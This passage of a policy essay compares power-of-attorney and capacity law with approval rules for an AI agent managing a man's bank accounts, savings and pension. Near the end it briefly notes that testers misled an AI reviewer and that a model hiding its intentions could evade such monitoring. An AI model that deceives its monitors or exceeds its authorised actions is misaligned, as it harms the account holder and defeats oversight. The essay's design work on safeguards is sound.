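Edith's son, here called Paul, is 52 and has no impairment. He has £2,500 in his current account, £40,000 in savings and a workplace pension worth £180,000, which will go to his partner if he dies. He asks an AI agent to manage the household's money. The table suggests an approval requirement for each of five things the agent might do.

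| Action | Suggested approval requirement | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reading balances | One permission, limited to named accounts and easy to withdraw | Routine work under a general power of attorney |
| Paying an £80 water bill | Standing permission, with limits on the payee, each payment and the monthly total | Paying bills under a general power; limits like those on an attorney's small gifts |
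| Moving £30,000 of savings | Specific approval each time, after an explanation from the bank | The longer list for a large gift in *MacDougall* |
| Changing the pension beneficiary | Paul does it himself | Express authority under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act |
| Giving another agent access | Paul grants it himself, for stated accounts, purposes and dates | The four points in *Re K*; express authority to delegate |

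Reading a balance moves no money, so Paul should not have to approve it every morning. But he cannot take back information once the agent has sent it to someone else, so the permission should not let the agent share what it reads. Cyber Daily's *Experts highlight the risks of OpenAI's new financial adviser service* (2026) reports that OpenAI already lets users link a bank account so it can analyse their spending. Rules for browsing agents are stricter, and Anthropic makes Claude ask before it opens a financial site.

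For the water bill, the comparison supports a looser rule than the developers' current rules. An £80 payment is 0.2% of Paul's savings, and a human attorney could make it without asking. Suppose Paul allows payments of up to £150 to companies he has listed. With no other limit, the agent could use up his savings in 267 permitted payments. A monthly limit of £600 would cap the loss at 1.5% of his savings before he next checks.

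The list of payees matters as much as the amount. A criminal could send a false water bill with new bank details, and the agent might pay it. Paul should therefore have to approve any payment to a new payee, or to new bank details for an old one, even if it is only £5.

The approval needed for moving £30,000 depends on where the money goes. Suppose the agent finds a savings account with a better rate that locks the money away for two years. Paul would still own the money, so this is not a gift, and an attorney with general authority could probably make the transfer. But Paul would have only £10,000 left in his old savings account. Before approving, he should see that figure, the penalty for early withdrawal, any large bills due within two years, and whether the agent's provider earns a commission.

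If the money were going to someone else, the transfer would be more like a gift, and the confirmation should state plainly that Paul will get nothing back. Unlike Jeanne MacDougall, he would not have to review his relatives' claims on his money. That requirement helps a court decide whether an impaired person can make the choice, but a capable man can give his savings to anyone he likes without explaining his reasons to an app.

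Changing the pension beneficiary costs Paul nothing while he is alive. But if the agent enters the wrong name, the mistake may go unnoticed until after his death, when he cannot correct it. Under American law, a human agent could make the change with express authority. The rule for Paul's AI agent should be stricter, because express authority is useful when a principal may have lost the capacity to act, and Paul can fill in the one line on the form himself in a few minutes. The agent can find the form and explain it, but Paul should send it to the pension provider.

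Finally, suppose the agent wants to give a tax-preparation agent access to Paul's accounts. If the second agent can only read last year's statements, Paul has little to understand, though he should still grant the access himself through his bank. If it can make payments, he should understand that it can spend his money, how much it can spend, and how he can stop it. The first agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has. Claude Code applies a similar principle to the helper agents it creates. In auto mode, it ignores any looser permission setting a helper brings and checks each of the helper's actions under the same rules.

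### Where the comparison fails

Capacity law protects people whose minds are impaired. Most people who use AI agents have no such impairment, but they may know little about computer security or pensions. The usual test is whether someone could understand an act if another person explained it fully. These users would nearly always pass, even if they had approved a transfer without reading it. Copying the capacity test directly would therefore give them almost no protection.

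The rules that require actual understanding, such as knowledge and approval for wills, are more useful. Approval of a few serious actions could work similarly. Before moving £30,000, for instance, Paul might have to enter the amount he will have left, which he could not do without looking. This would test whether he was paying attention, and inattention was probably the main problem in Anthropic's experiment. The commands were clearly dangerous, and many of the testers might well have recognised the danger if they had read them.

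The presumption of capacity does not carry over to AI agents either. Courts presume that people can decide because a wrong finding of incapacity takes away their freedom to marry or to give away their property. An agent that asks Paul before acting does not take away his freedom, because he can still approve the action or do it himself. The agent should therefore ask whenever it is unclear whether he has authorised an action.

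But the earlier model of the two mistakes left out a harm of needless questions. Each prompt wastes a few seconds and makes people less likely to read the next one. Courts have never had this problem, because people rarely sign many wills in a short time. The lesson about longer explanations therefore applies only to rare and serious actions. For routine ones, limits on payees and totals will usually protect Paul better than another prompt. Automatic review can also help, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

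Courts also have more time to decide than an agent's principal does. The judge in *Leonard* could hear witnesses and weigh medical evidence, while Paul may approve a payment in two seconds. A court can set aside a gift and order the recipient to repay it. A human attorney who misuses a power may have to compensate for the loss, but an AI agent has no money of its own, and Google's terms leave the user responsible for its mistakes. So protection has to come mostly before the action. For a large transfer, the bank could wait a day before sending the money, so that Paul could cancel the transfer instead of having to recover the money afterward.

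If a dispute arises, software can keep much better evidence than most solicitors do. A log could record what Paul saw, when he approved it and what the agent then did. Codex can already record approval decisions and the results of actions, although OpenAI leaves this reporting off by default.

The lesson about independent explanation is the hardest to apply. A solicitor can see a client alone, but Paul may have no source of information about a task except the agent that wants to complete it. A second AI model is better than nothing, though it may come from the same company and make the same mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than it should, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer is no defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

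Human checks have also failed, as in *The Public Guardian v RI*, where an independent certificate provider was wrong about the man's capacity. The best independent source on Paul's money is usually the institution that holds it. His bank knows the balance and the payee, and his pension provider knows the current beneficiary, so neither has to rely on the agent's account of what it is about to do.
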